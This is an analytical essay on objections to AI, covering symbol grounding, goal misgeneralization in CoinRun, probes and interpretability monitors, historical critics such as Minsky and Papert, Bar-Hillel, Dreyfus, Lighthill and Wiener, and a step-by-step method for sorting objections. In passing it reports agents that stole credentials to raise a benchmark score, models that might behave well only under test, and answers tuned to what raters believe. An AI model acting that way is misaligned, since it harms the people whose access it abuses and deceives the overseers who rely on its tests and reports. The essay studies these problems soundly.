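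The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions that are together enough to ground an internal state. The state must carry information about a thing through a causal connection to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Some neurons in the visual system meet both conditions for edges, because edges cause them to fire and evolution kept them because they detect edges. The second condition also explains how a representation can be wrong, since a neuron that fires when there is no edge is failing to perform its function.

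Language models can meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our word for it still refers to uranium, because we learned it from a chain of people that leads back to someone who has. The second condition is harder, because predicting the next word concerns only words. In their 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback can supply what is missing. Developers ask people to rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true, and then train the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. The model's success then depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude only that the model's internal states can be about things, not that it understands anything.

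Harnad was not persuaded by this. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he agreed that most words can get their meaning from other words, which is how blind people learn a great deal about colour. But a blind person starts with words they have connected to things through touch, hearing and action. Harnad estimated that about 1,000 such words would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. A model that handles only text has none, so it can only connect words to other words. He would count a robot's words as grounded if it could recognise and handle the things they refer to, on a scale comparable to a human life. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he therefore distinguished Turing's typed test from a harder one that also requires a robot's abilities. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded, for much the same reason.

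Masi objects that if human feedback connects a model's words to the world, people are doing the connecting, and the problem has only moved from the machine to them. On Masi's view, sensors and a robot body wouldn't be enough either, because meaning also requires conscious experience.

Harnad seems to have the stronger argument of the two, since he explains what is missing and what would supply it. Depending on other people for meaning can't by itself disqualify a model, or most of our own words would be meaningless too. But neither argument gives us much reason to expect a particular failure. Masi does claim that language models struggle with abstract thinking, but that is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026. If the dispute is only about whether a model's words mean anything *to the model*, it isn't relevant to capability or alignment.

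The account based on feedback has a weakness that matters more in practice, which is that people reward answers for seeming true to them rather than for being true. Because the two usually coincide, the rewards fit "say what is true" and "say what the raters will believe" about equally well. Good performance during training therefore can't show which of these the model has learned. That is a question about reference, and the answer affects how the model behaves.

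### The coin and the end of the level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a simple example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right end, and the agent became good at reaching it.

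The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent often ran straight past it to the end of the level, still jumping over the obstacles and avoiding the monsters. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it was not pursuing the coin.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from Russell's problem of an objective that leaves something out, because CoinRun's designers rewarded exactly what they wanted. But throughout training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned identical rewards, so the rewards couldn't determine which goal the agent learned.

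A philosopher might doubt that the agent has goals, or that anything inside it refers to coins. We can state the problem without settling either question. Two things always occurred together in training. When they occur separately, the agent's behaviour follows one of them, and anyone relying on the agent needs to know which.

The failure in CoinRun is easy to remedy. When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. They could do this because they knew that the coin and the end of the level went together, and could easily separate them. But the developers of a customer service system might use a customer's rating as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for whether the system solved the customer's problem. To separate the two, they need to find satisfied customers whose problems weren't solved, and those are hard to identify because they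 don't complain.

Language models make part of this easier. A developer can tell a model in words to get the coin, and the model will usually interpret the instruction correctly, but that doesn't guarantee that it will do what the developer intends.

This part of the symbol grounding problem remains, and it matters for alignment. Harnad asked how a symbol comes to stand for one thing rather than another. If a capable system has something like a goal, we have to ask how that goal comes to be about one thing rather than another, and we can't infer the answer from the system's competence.

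### Finding the state that stands for what we care about

An obvious response is to look inside the system. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues did this with an agent that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. They found 11 components of the network that tracked where the cheese was, and could partly steer the agent towards a place they chose by editing these components. But the network also moved the agent towards the corner itself, so no single internal state was "the goal".

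The researchers in that case knew to look for cheese, but it's easy to look for the wrong concept. In the Othello experiment, the simplest kind of probe did poorly when Li and colleagues used it to find black and white discs. Neel Nanda and others later found that the same kind of probe worked well for finding which discs belonged to the player about to move, so the information had been there in a simple form all along.

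We can also find the wrong state without noticing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond. To read from the AI's internal activity whether the diamond is safe, we label examples "safe" or "stolen" after watching the camera footage, then train a probe to reproduce our labels. The probe might find the AI's representation of the diamond, or it might find a representation of what a person watching the footage would believe. This is the same problem as with the CoinRun agent, because both representations fit every label we can give. They differ only when a thief fools the camera, and then our label is wrong too.

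Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed how easily this can happen in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They tested a method that avoids human labels by searching for a pattern inside the model that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. When they randomly added "banana" or "shed" to the end of each prompt, the method tended to detect which word was present instead of whether the statement was true.

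Editing a network's internal state, as in the Othello and maze experiments, gives better evidence because it shows that the network uses that state. But an edit that works in the situations researchers have tried may not work in others, and a large model has far more internal states than anyone can test one by one.

Tools for reading a model's internal activity have improved. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a new version of a "lens" for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The lens estimates how small changes in the internal activity would affect the model's output. The new version discards groups of activity patterns that give poor readings, and it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into ordinary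 text.

Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such methods, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

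Lindsey also explains why the need is growing. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers will therefore depend more on reading models' internal activity. If a monitor translates some of that activity as "the customer is happy", researchers still have to find out whether it tracks the customer's happiness or the customer's rating. To do that, they need a case where the two differ.

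## Objections that were right, wholly or in part

The four classic objections predicted poorly what machines would be unable to do, but that isn't a good reason for people who build AI to ignore arguments from general principles. Several other critics identified real limits, and a warning from 1960 about giving machines the wrong purpose still holds. Most of these critics were right about the machines of their time and wrong about later ones, so we need to know which machines each claim was meant to cover.

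### What one threshold unit cannot do

In the 1960s many research groups experimented with perceptrons, early machines that learned to recognise patterns. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) defines a perceptron as a machine that carries out many small tests on its input, multiplies each result by a weight, and adds up the products. It outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. People train it by adjusting the weights.

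In the simplest kind, each test just reads one input. Such a machine can't compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, proves this with four inequalities. Suppose the machine outputs 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is at least 0, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. Then:

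- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b < 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, and so is w₁ + w₂ + b. But the last inequality requires it to be negative. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training can't find any that do.

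A "hidden layer" of two units between the inputs and the output removes the limit. One hidden unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5, which happens when at least one input is 1. The other outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.5, which happens unless both inputs are 1. The final unit outputs 1 only if both hidden units do, so the network computes exclusive-or.

Minsky and Papert also proved limits on perceptrons with more elaborate tests. For example, if each test covers only a small region of a picture, a perceptron can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece. They imagined a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end would join the pieces, but changing both ends would leave the figure in two pieces. No test covers both ends, so the two changes affect the total separately. If either change alone raises the total past the threshold, both together raise it even more, and the perceptron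 wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or problem again, in a task that people wanted machines to do.

The book's theorems are still true, but its guess about networks with more layers was wrong. According to the quotation site Quotewise, the book described an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", though it also called testing that judgment an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, since the book invited others to prove the guess wrong. Networks with more layers also faced a real obstacle in 1969. *Breaking Through*, another chapter of the course, explains that people could design a hidden layer by hand if they already knew the function they wanted, but had no practical way to train one from examples. Paul Werbos described backpropagation,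 a method for doing this, in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986.

*Minsky and Papert's Analysis* describes how many readers went much further than the book *Perceptrons* did, by applying its theorems about single-layer perceptrons to all neural networks. Funding for neural networks fell for about 15 years, although the book was only one of the causes.

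### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure because they know a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

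Other researchers hoped that a program could find a word's right meaning by looking at enough of the surrounding words. He replied that a program associating pens with inkstands would correctly choose the writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, so the program needs information about which things fit inside which.

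His colleagues asked why they couldn't just give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know a limitless number of facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work these facts out when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the right inferences in the right circumstances.

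Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world and that the programs of 1960 lacked it. But machines could acquire that knowledge. Language models learn much about the sizes and uses of things from text, without anyone writing an encyclopedia for them. They translate his example, "The box was in the pen", correctly. That alone is weak evidence, because they were probably trained on discussions of this famous sentence, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind.

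Bar-Hillel's practical advice was much better than his claim about imaginable programs. He ruled out fully automatic, high-quality translation only for "the foreseeable future", and admitted that some articles might contain no sentence like his example. But as long as such sentences sometimes turned up, people would have to correct the machine's output. He recommended designing systems with this in mind, which was good advice for decades. Bar-Hillel (1962) dropped the time limit and said automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, a claim that is much harder to defend today.

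### An outsider against the experts

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten people spend a summer at Dartmouth College studying AI. They expected significant progress on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal careful and well informed. McCarthy and his colleagues had direct experience of what computers could do, and at the time their proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, but it badly underestimated how hard these problems were.

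In his 1965 paper *Alchemy and AI*, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, predicted that the optimism of the day would fade. He had noticed that early successes repeatedly led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Language is ambiguous, people understand it partly from context, and they recognise objects through processes they aren't conscious of, so he expected programs that worked very differently to struggle.

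In their 2014 assessment, Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" and judged that he was often right for the right reasons. They also found that he had pushed his conclusions too far. He was right about programs that followed explicit symbolic rules, but he also suggested that computers themselves might be near the limit of their abilities, and that people would eventually have to think about "non-digital automata" instead. He was wrong about that. By 2014, digital computers could beat everyone at chess and had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with its ambiguous clues.

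It's hard to say how much credit Dreyfus deserves. Someone who always predicts disappointment will be right whenever a field stalls, so one success is weak evidence of good judgement. The programs did fail on the difficulties he had named, which counts in his favour. But Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend trusting outsiders in general, because most outsiders' predictions are wrong and in 1965 there was little to show that his were better. They think the experts should have allowed that he might be right and watched to see whether the pattern of excitement and disappointment continued.

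### Too many possibilities

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician outside the field, for an independent view of AI. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, he wrote the *Lighthill Report* (1973), which singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of the field's disappointments. The term refers to the extremely fast growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets bigger.

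Suppose a program has 30 options at every step. Looking ten steps ahead means examining 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion. A computer 1,000 times faster could look only about two steps further in the same time, because two more steps multiply the work by 900. This is why Lighthill thought faster machines wouldn't solve this problem for the theorem-proving programs of the time.

Some programs did well because they used heuristics, which Lighthill described as stored human knowledge about a particular kind of problem. Chess programs, for example, evaluated positions with formulas people had devised, and played like experienced amateurs. He considered this a setback for AI because the intelligence came from the programmers.

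McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were a way to reduce it. If a heuristic picks out the three most promising of the 30 options at each step, a program has to examine only 59,049 sequences to look ten steps ahead. The explosion rules out examining every sequence, but a program that chooses well can still solve many large problems. The heuristics don't have to come from people. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned, by playing against itself, which chess moves were worth examining.

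Lighthill had found a real limit on the search methods of his day, the combinatorial explosion. He also reported a general view, which proved correct, that nobody would build a broad learning system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century. He refused to base anything on speculation about what might happen after that. His scepticism about general-purpose AI went further than the combinatorial explosion justified, but a funding council deciding what to support in 1973 had good reason to care about a limit that might last 25 years. His report damaged British academics' confidence in AI for almost a decade.

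### The purpose put into the machine

The objections so far concern capability. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) raised one about alignment. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He wanted people to reject the assumption that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. His concern was that people inferred from this assumption that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

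Norbert Wiener's main worry was speed. People might not understand a machine's behaviour until after it had finished acting. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned military strategy from a war game could also win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted.

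Wiener warned that if a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that we can't intervene, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's warning has held up well. Knight Capital's faulty trading software is almost exactly the kind of case he described, and later experiments with proxies also support it. The warning would matter much less if machines with badly specified objectives reliably did what their designers meant. Language models do often interpret a careless request sensibly, so they are less literal than the genies in the fairy tales Wiener cited. But the agents that stole credentials while trying to raise a benchmark score show that we can't depend on this.

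Wiener's account was also incomplete. The designers of CoinRun rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, which was exactly what they wanted, and it still learned to run past the coin. So putting the right purpose into a machine's training isn't always enough. Wiener's stronger claim, that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together, had much weaker support. He based it on an analogy with clever Greek slaves, who he thought must often have dominated their Roman masters. Those slaves had interests of their own before anyone enslaved them, and a machine might not.

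### A theorem that rules out almost nothing

A mathematical proof is not enough to make an objection relevant, though the perceptron theorems might suggest that it is. The "no free lunch" theorems, which critics have used against general intelligence, are a counterexample. Roughly, they establish that no method of searching or learning is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem.

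Suppose, for example, that a program sees three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a fourth. The 16 possible four-digit sequences form eight pairs that differ only in the last digit. Any rule the program follows gets exactly one sequence in each pair right, so it scores 8 out of 16.

The result depends on giving all 16 sequences equal weight. The world is full of regularities, so a rule that exploits them can do very well on the problems people face and fail only on problems that nobody will ever meet. This is why Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Bruce Edmonds's argument from these theorems put almost no constraint on the future of AI. The theorems also apply to human brains, yet people are good at many things.

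The objection is partly right, because a learner does need assumptions suited to its problems. Minsky and Papert similarly wrote that significant learning requires "significant prior structure". But their theorems also showed that a particular type of machine couldn't do a particular task, which gave people building that machine a reason to change it.

### The historical verdicts

The table lists the main historical cases, including the classic objections and two later arguments related to them. "Bears on" refers to the original claim, but the part of that claim that survived may bear on something else.

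| Objection | Bears on | What happened to the original conclusion | Surviving part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 1840s: machines originate nothing | Capability, alignment | Sensible about the Analytical Engine, wrong about later machines | None |
| Wiener, 1960: a fast machine may pursue the wrong purpose | Alignment | Held | The whole warning, under its stated condition |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no program can translate well without world knowledge, and none can have it | Capability | Right about the need, wrong that machines couldn't meet it | Translation requires knowledge of the world |
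| Lucas, 1961, and Penrose, 1989: Gödel's theorems separate minds from machines | Capability | Failed, and the theorems don't limit fallible systems in the way claimed | An obstacle for agents that must prove their successors safe |
| Dreyfus, 1965: computers are near their limits | Capability | Right about symbolic programs, wrong about digital computers | Context and ambiguity are hard for explicit rules |
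| Minsky and Papert, 1969: perceptrons can't compute some simple functions | Capability | Theorems hold, but the guess about more layers failed | A network's design limits what it can represent |
| Frame problem, from 1969: machines can't keep track of what matters | Capability | Right about some logical methods, wrong about computers in general | Instructions leave out most of what people want, which bears on alignment |
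| Lighthill, 1973: the combinatorial explosion defeats general programs | Capability | Right about the search methods of the time | Large searches need good guidance |
| Searle, 1980: running a program isn't enough for understanding | Neither | Still disputed | Possible relevance to moral status |
| Symbol grounding, 1990, and the octopus, 2020: text alone can't supply meaning | Capability, in the octopus version | The octopus prediction did badly | How a system's goal comes to be about one thing rather than another, which bears on alignment |
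| No free lunch, as an argument against general intelligence | Neither | True theorems that rule out almost nothing | Learners need suitable assumptions |
| Searle, 2014: machines without consciousness won't turn on people | Alignment | Failed, because harm doesn't require real motives | None |

Most of the claims about capability that proved right were about a particular method and gave a reason why it would fail. The same critics tended to go wrong when they extended their claims to every possible method, as Bar-Hillel did with "imaginable" programs and Dreyfus did with digital computers. Forecasts with a time limit also did better than forecasts of "never". Wiener's warning covers machines of any design, but it is conditional. The case is much weaker for his unconditional claim that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together.

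Expertise in AI doesn't distinguish the objections that were right from those that were wrong. Dreyfus and Lighthill were outsiders and were at least partly right, while Minsky, a leading AI researcher, guessed wrong about networks with more layers.

Logic explains part of this pattern. "No program can translate this sentence" implies "today's programs can't translate it", so the narrower claim was always more likely to be true. The narrow claims were still useful, because someone choosing how to build a translation system in 1960, or a pattern recogniser in 1969, would have avoided wasted work by listening to them.

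These cases are weak evidence because the sample is small, hand-picked and judged in hindsight. People remember objections that were influential or turned out to be right, and nobody has counted the forgotten ones. The cases also aren't independent, since Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Lighthill were all partly describing the same weakness, that early programs had little general knowledge and no good way to acquire it. Wiener's is the only alignment objection in the table whose original conclusion held, and we can't establish a pattern from one case.

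Whether an objection was right also depends on which of its claims we score. Bar-Hillel was right to advise using human editors but wrong in his remark about imaginable programs. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people looking back tend to think events couldn't have gone differently, so they recommend judging a prediction by what its author wrote at the time and what people knew then. They gave no weight to Dreyfus's later denial that he had claimed AI was impossible.

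The method of scoring can greatly affect how accurate predictions appear. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them in random order. The volunteers judged the statements true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments, whereas in a review that Kurzweil commissioned, 102 of 108 predictions were rated correct. A fair test of foundational objections would similarly start with every objection published in a given period, and ideally hide the authors' names from the people scoring them. Without such a test, we can't use the table to estimate how often foundational objections turn out to be right.

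## Sorting an objection step by step, and the errors to expect

The tests drawn from the classic objections work best in a fixed order, together with three more that cover common weaknesses. At each step, an objection moves to the next step, is set aside with a verdict, or is returned for rewording. An objection that is set aside may still be true, but it gives people who build or align AI no reason to change what they expect.

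1. Restate the objection. Write down the most reasonable version that evidence could count against, and name the systems it covers. If it contains several claims, sort each one separately.
2. Look for a predicted failure. If there is none, the objection goes out as bearing on neither capability nor alignment. Otherwise it goes on, labelled with the one it bears on.
3. Check whether it proves too much. If the same reasoning would rule out something that already works, it goes back for a premise that explains why AI is different.
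4. Identify the standard of success it denies. If it rules out only perfection, it goes back, and someone has to work out what it implies about the actual risk.
5. Check any theorem it relies on. If real systems don't meet the theorem's conditions, the objection goes back without the theorem.
6. Find out whether the difficulty lies in the task or in the method. If another method avoids it, the objection goes on, but only against methods that have the difficulty.
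7. Look for substitutes for anything that machines supposedly lack. If substitutes do every relevant job, the objection goes out. Otherwise it goes on for the jobs that remain.
8. Ask what a researcher would do differently if the objection were true. If the answer is "nothing", it goes out. If not, the objection matters.

Checking whether an objection predicts a failure comes early because it is quick and sets aside arguments about a machine's inner nature before anyone studies their details. Asking what a researcher would do differently comes after the other steps because the answer depends on how far they have narrowed the claim. For example, the strongest version of Bar-Hillel's objection to machine translation implied that researchers should give up on it, while the narrower version implied that they should hire editors.

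A determined defender can reword an objection forever, so it should be reconsidered only if someone offers a new premise or a narrower claim. Before rejecting an objection, the person sorting it should list its true premises, because any part that still holds can be sorted from the first step as a new objection.

For example, someone might object that no hospital can trust an AI system to order its medicines, because the system learned from the past and the future may be different. If the objection is right, the system will order the wrong amounts when demand changes, which is a failure of capability.

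### Does it prove too much?

An argument proves too much if its premises would also rule out something that plainly exists. To check, we can replace the AI system in the argument with a compiler, an aircraft or a person, and see whether the conclusion still follows.

Compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions a machine can run, are a good comparison for arguments from logic. A compiler's output has to do the same thing as its input, and no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether both do the same thing. Reliable compilers are still possible. Programmers rely on compilers every day, and Xavier Leroy and colleagues built one, CompCert, with a computer-checked proof that its translations preserve a program's behaviour. They only had to prove this for the one translator they had designed, which doesn't require a method for comparing any two programs.

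Aircraft are a better comparison for arguments about untested situations. Nobody can test an aircraft in every combination of weather, load and wear, but flying is still very safe. Bookkeepers are a useful comparison for arguments about hidden motives. Employers can't read their bookkeepers' minds or watch them all day, yet many bookkeepers are trustworthy, and audits catch some of those who aren't.

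The medicine objection fails this test, because human pharmacists also learned from the past.

A fair comparison has to account for the ways AI differs from aircraft and bookkeepers. An AI system might behave better when it is being watched, which an aircraft can't do, and it can work in a thousand offices at once, which a dishonest bookkeeper can't. If an objection depends on a difference like this, its defender should state the difference as a premise. "A system that recognises tests may pass them and misbehave later" is a much better objection than "testing can't cover everything", because it doesn't apply to aircraft as well.

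The medicine objection can also be improved. A pharmacist may hear about an outbreak on the news before anyone needs more medicine, while a system that sees only past orders can't detect it until orders change. This version of the objection no longer rules out pharmacists, so it can move to the next step.

### Which standard of success does it deny?

"Nobody can make AI safe" might mean that no system will ever be free of failures. It might mean that there can be no general guarantee, such as a procedure that certifies every safe system and rejects every unsafe one. Or it might mean that the risk will always be too high to accept. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, even if no procedure can certify every safe system, engineers may still be able to show that a particular system is safe enough.

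Suppose an AI system fails once in a million actions and performs a billion actions a day. It will fail about 1,000 times a day, so anyone who claimed it was perfectly safe was wrong. Whether the risk is tolerable depends on what the failures do. If they are badly formatted emails, hardly anyone will care. If one failure in 10,000 causes a death, the system will kill someone about every ten days, and most people would want to know what benefit could justify that.

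The average also leaves out how failures cluster. A system that has no failures for 999 days and then a million in one day also averages 1,000 failures a day. Clustering matters for AI because many copies of a model share the same faults. A hospital can probably cope with one wrong order, but it may not cope if every hospital in the country places the same wrong order that morning.

People can sometimes test whether a risk is tolerable. If a system completes three million independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million times, provided the trials resemble real use. That condition is often the weak point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and advises reading the results alongside evidence that the model can recognise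 evaluations. This is a good reason not to treat the tests as a guarantee, but to show that the risk is intolerable, a critic would also need evidence about how often the model fails in use and how much harm it does.

### What would anyone do differently?

An objection can predict a real failure and still change nothing if people already allow for that failure. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call such a point "priced in". For example, it is true that language models sometimes make things up, but a developer who already checks every answer against a reliable source would do nothing new on hearing it.

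A useful answer names a decision and someone who could make it. If the reworded medicine objection is true, the hospital should test the system on records of past outbreaks before using it. The engineers could also add public health reports to the data it receives, which might provide the kind of information the pharmacist gets from the newspaper.

Deciding not to build something counts as doing something differently. An objection showing that nobody could control a certain kind of system would matter a great deal, even if it left engineers with nothing to fix.

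### Misses and false alarms

Anyone who sorts objections will sometimes set aside one that matters (a miss) and sometimes flag one that doesn't (a false alarm).

Suppose 10 out of 200 objections matter, and a sorter catches 90% of those 10 but wrongly flags 20% of the other 190. The sorter flags 47 objections, of which 9 matter and 38 are false alarms, and misses one that matters. Although the sorter is right about 161 of the 200 objections, about four in five flags are false alarms, because objections that don't matter are so much more common.

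A stricter sorter might catch only 60% of the objections that matter and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. It would flag 25 objections, 19 of them wrongly, and miss four. If a researcher needs a week to investigate each flag, the stricter sorter saves 19 weeks of wasted work but misses three more objections that matter than the more lenient one. The more lenient sorter is therefore better if a miss does more harm than losing about six weeks of work. A serious flaw in how a company controls its AI systems could easily do more harm than that.

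Misses also tend to last longer than false alarms, because investigating a flagged objection can show that it doesn't matter, while people rarely return to one they have dismissed. Missing a sound objection about capability often leads to wasted effort on a method that visibly fails. Missing one about alignment may be worse, because a system can seem to do what people want until it is in wide use.

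False alarms are harmful unless people respond by investigating. Readers who stretched the theorems in *Perceptrons* to cover all neural networks helped deprive a good method of funding for years. A false alarm about capability can also be dangerous, because people don't prepare for a system they think is impossible.

### How reliable is this kind of judgement?

The rates in that example are invented, and the nearest real measurements are not very encouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

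Before the discussions, researchers in one pair agreed with a preference from the other pair only 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, the other pair agreed 68% of the time.

For their final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree on 77% of these unusually clear cases. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The others were near chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

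Some of the models' errors had little to do with a proposal's merits. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to focus on this.

The study is only indirect evidence about judging objections, because it measured agreement with researchers rather than correctness, and it covered proposals. It was also small, and the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Still, if experienced people agree this little about which research is worth doing, nobody should assume one person's verdict on a difficult objection is 90% reliable.

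Models do much better when an experiment decides who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on fixed research problems, and estimated that the best model needed less than half the computing that the best human expert did to reach the same score. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce deception in AI models, and the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Open-ended choices are harder. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The agents matched human researchers on broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. For now, it seems sensible to use AI to run the experiments an objection suggests, and to be more careful about using it to judge whether the objection matters.

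Cooper and colleagues studied a task closer to sorting objections, and their results are more encouraging. They collected 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, ethics and other subjects, and rated each critique's centrality (how much the point it attacks matters to the position) separately from its strength (how well the attack succeeds). For example, an objection to utilitarianism based on infinite value may be hard to answer but barely affects someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

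In one test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing them. They reduced nearly all their large disagreements to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. They could agree on how strong a critique was even when they held opposite views about its conclusion. So people who disagree about whether anyone can align AI may still agree on how strong a particular argument is. But the raters had created the dataset together, and a group with less in common might agree less.

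In both studies, people often disagreed because they had understood the text differently. Misreading accounted for 17% of the disagreements in *TASTE*, and different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave accounted for 23%. So it makes sense for two people to restate an objection separately and compare their versions before either judges it.

### Common mistakes

People often dismiss an objection because it resembles a bad one. Someone who knows what is wrong with Lucas's argument might hear "Gödel" and dismiss the Löbian obstacle, which is a real problem for agents that must prove their successors safe. The only way to tell such objections apart is to check their premises, which takes longer than noticing the resemblance.

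It is also easy to answer the weakest version of an objection and miss a stronger one that shows the argument is bad. One argument in Cooper and colleagues' dataset tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored its strength between 0 and 0.1, and I think they were right, because reporting someone's moral belief doesn't commit us to it. Another critique objects that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. All three raters gave this critique a 1.

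The part of an objection that still holds is easy to miss if it concerns a different question from the original. The frame problem began as an objection about capability, but the part that remains is about alignment. Someone who stopped considering the problem once machines could plan would have missed that part.

The failure of past objections is a good reason to think the next one is probably wrong, but it doesn't show which ones are exceptions. People are still tempted to dismiss new objections without reading them. In the example with 200 objections, someone who did this every time would be right 95% of the time but would miss all 10 that mattered. Sceptics make the same mistake when they treat AI's past disappointments as proof that it will fail again.

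### A record form

A written record makes these mistakes easier to spot and lets other people check a verdict or reopen it later. Two people should fill in the form separately and keep a copy of their first answers when they revise them. The last column uses the medicine example.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | The author, the date and the exact words | No hospital can trust an AI system to order its medicines, because the future may differ from the past |
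| Restated claim | The most reasonable version that evidence could count against | A system that sees only past orders will order too late in an outbreak |
| Systems covered | The method and the date | Systems that forecast from past orders, 2026 |
| Predicted failure | What would go wrong, and whether it concerns capability, alignment or neither | Shortages early in an outbreak (capability) |
| Proves too much? | Anything that works but that the argument would rule out | The original claim ruled out pharmacists, but the restated one doesn't |
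| Standard denied | Perfection, a general guarantee or tolerable risk, with numbers if possible | Tolerable risk: at most one day a year without an essential medicine |
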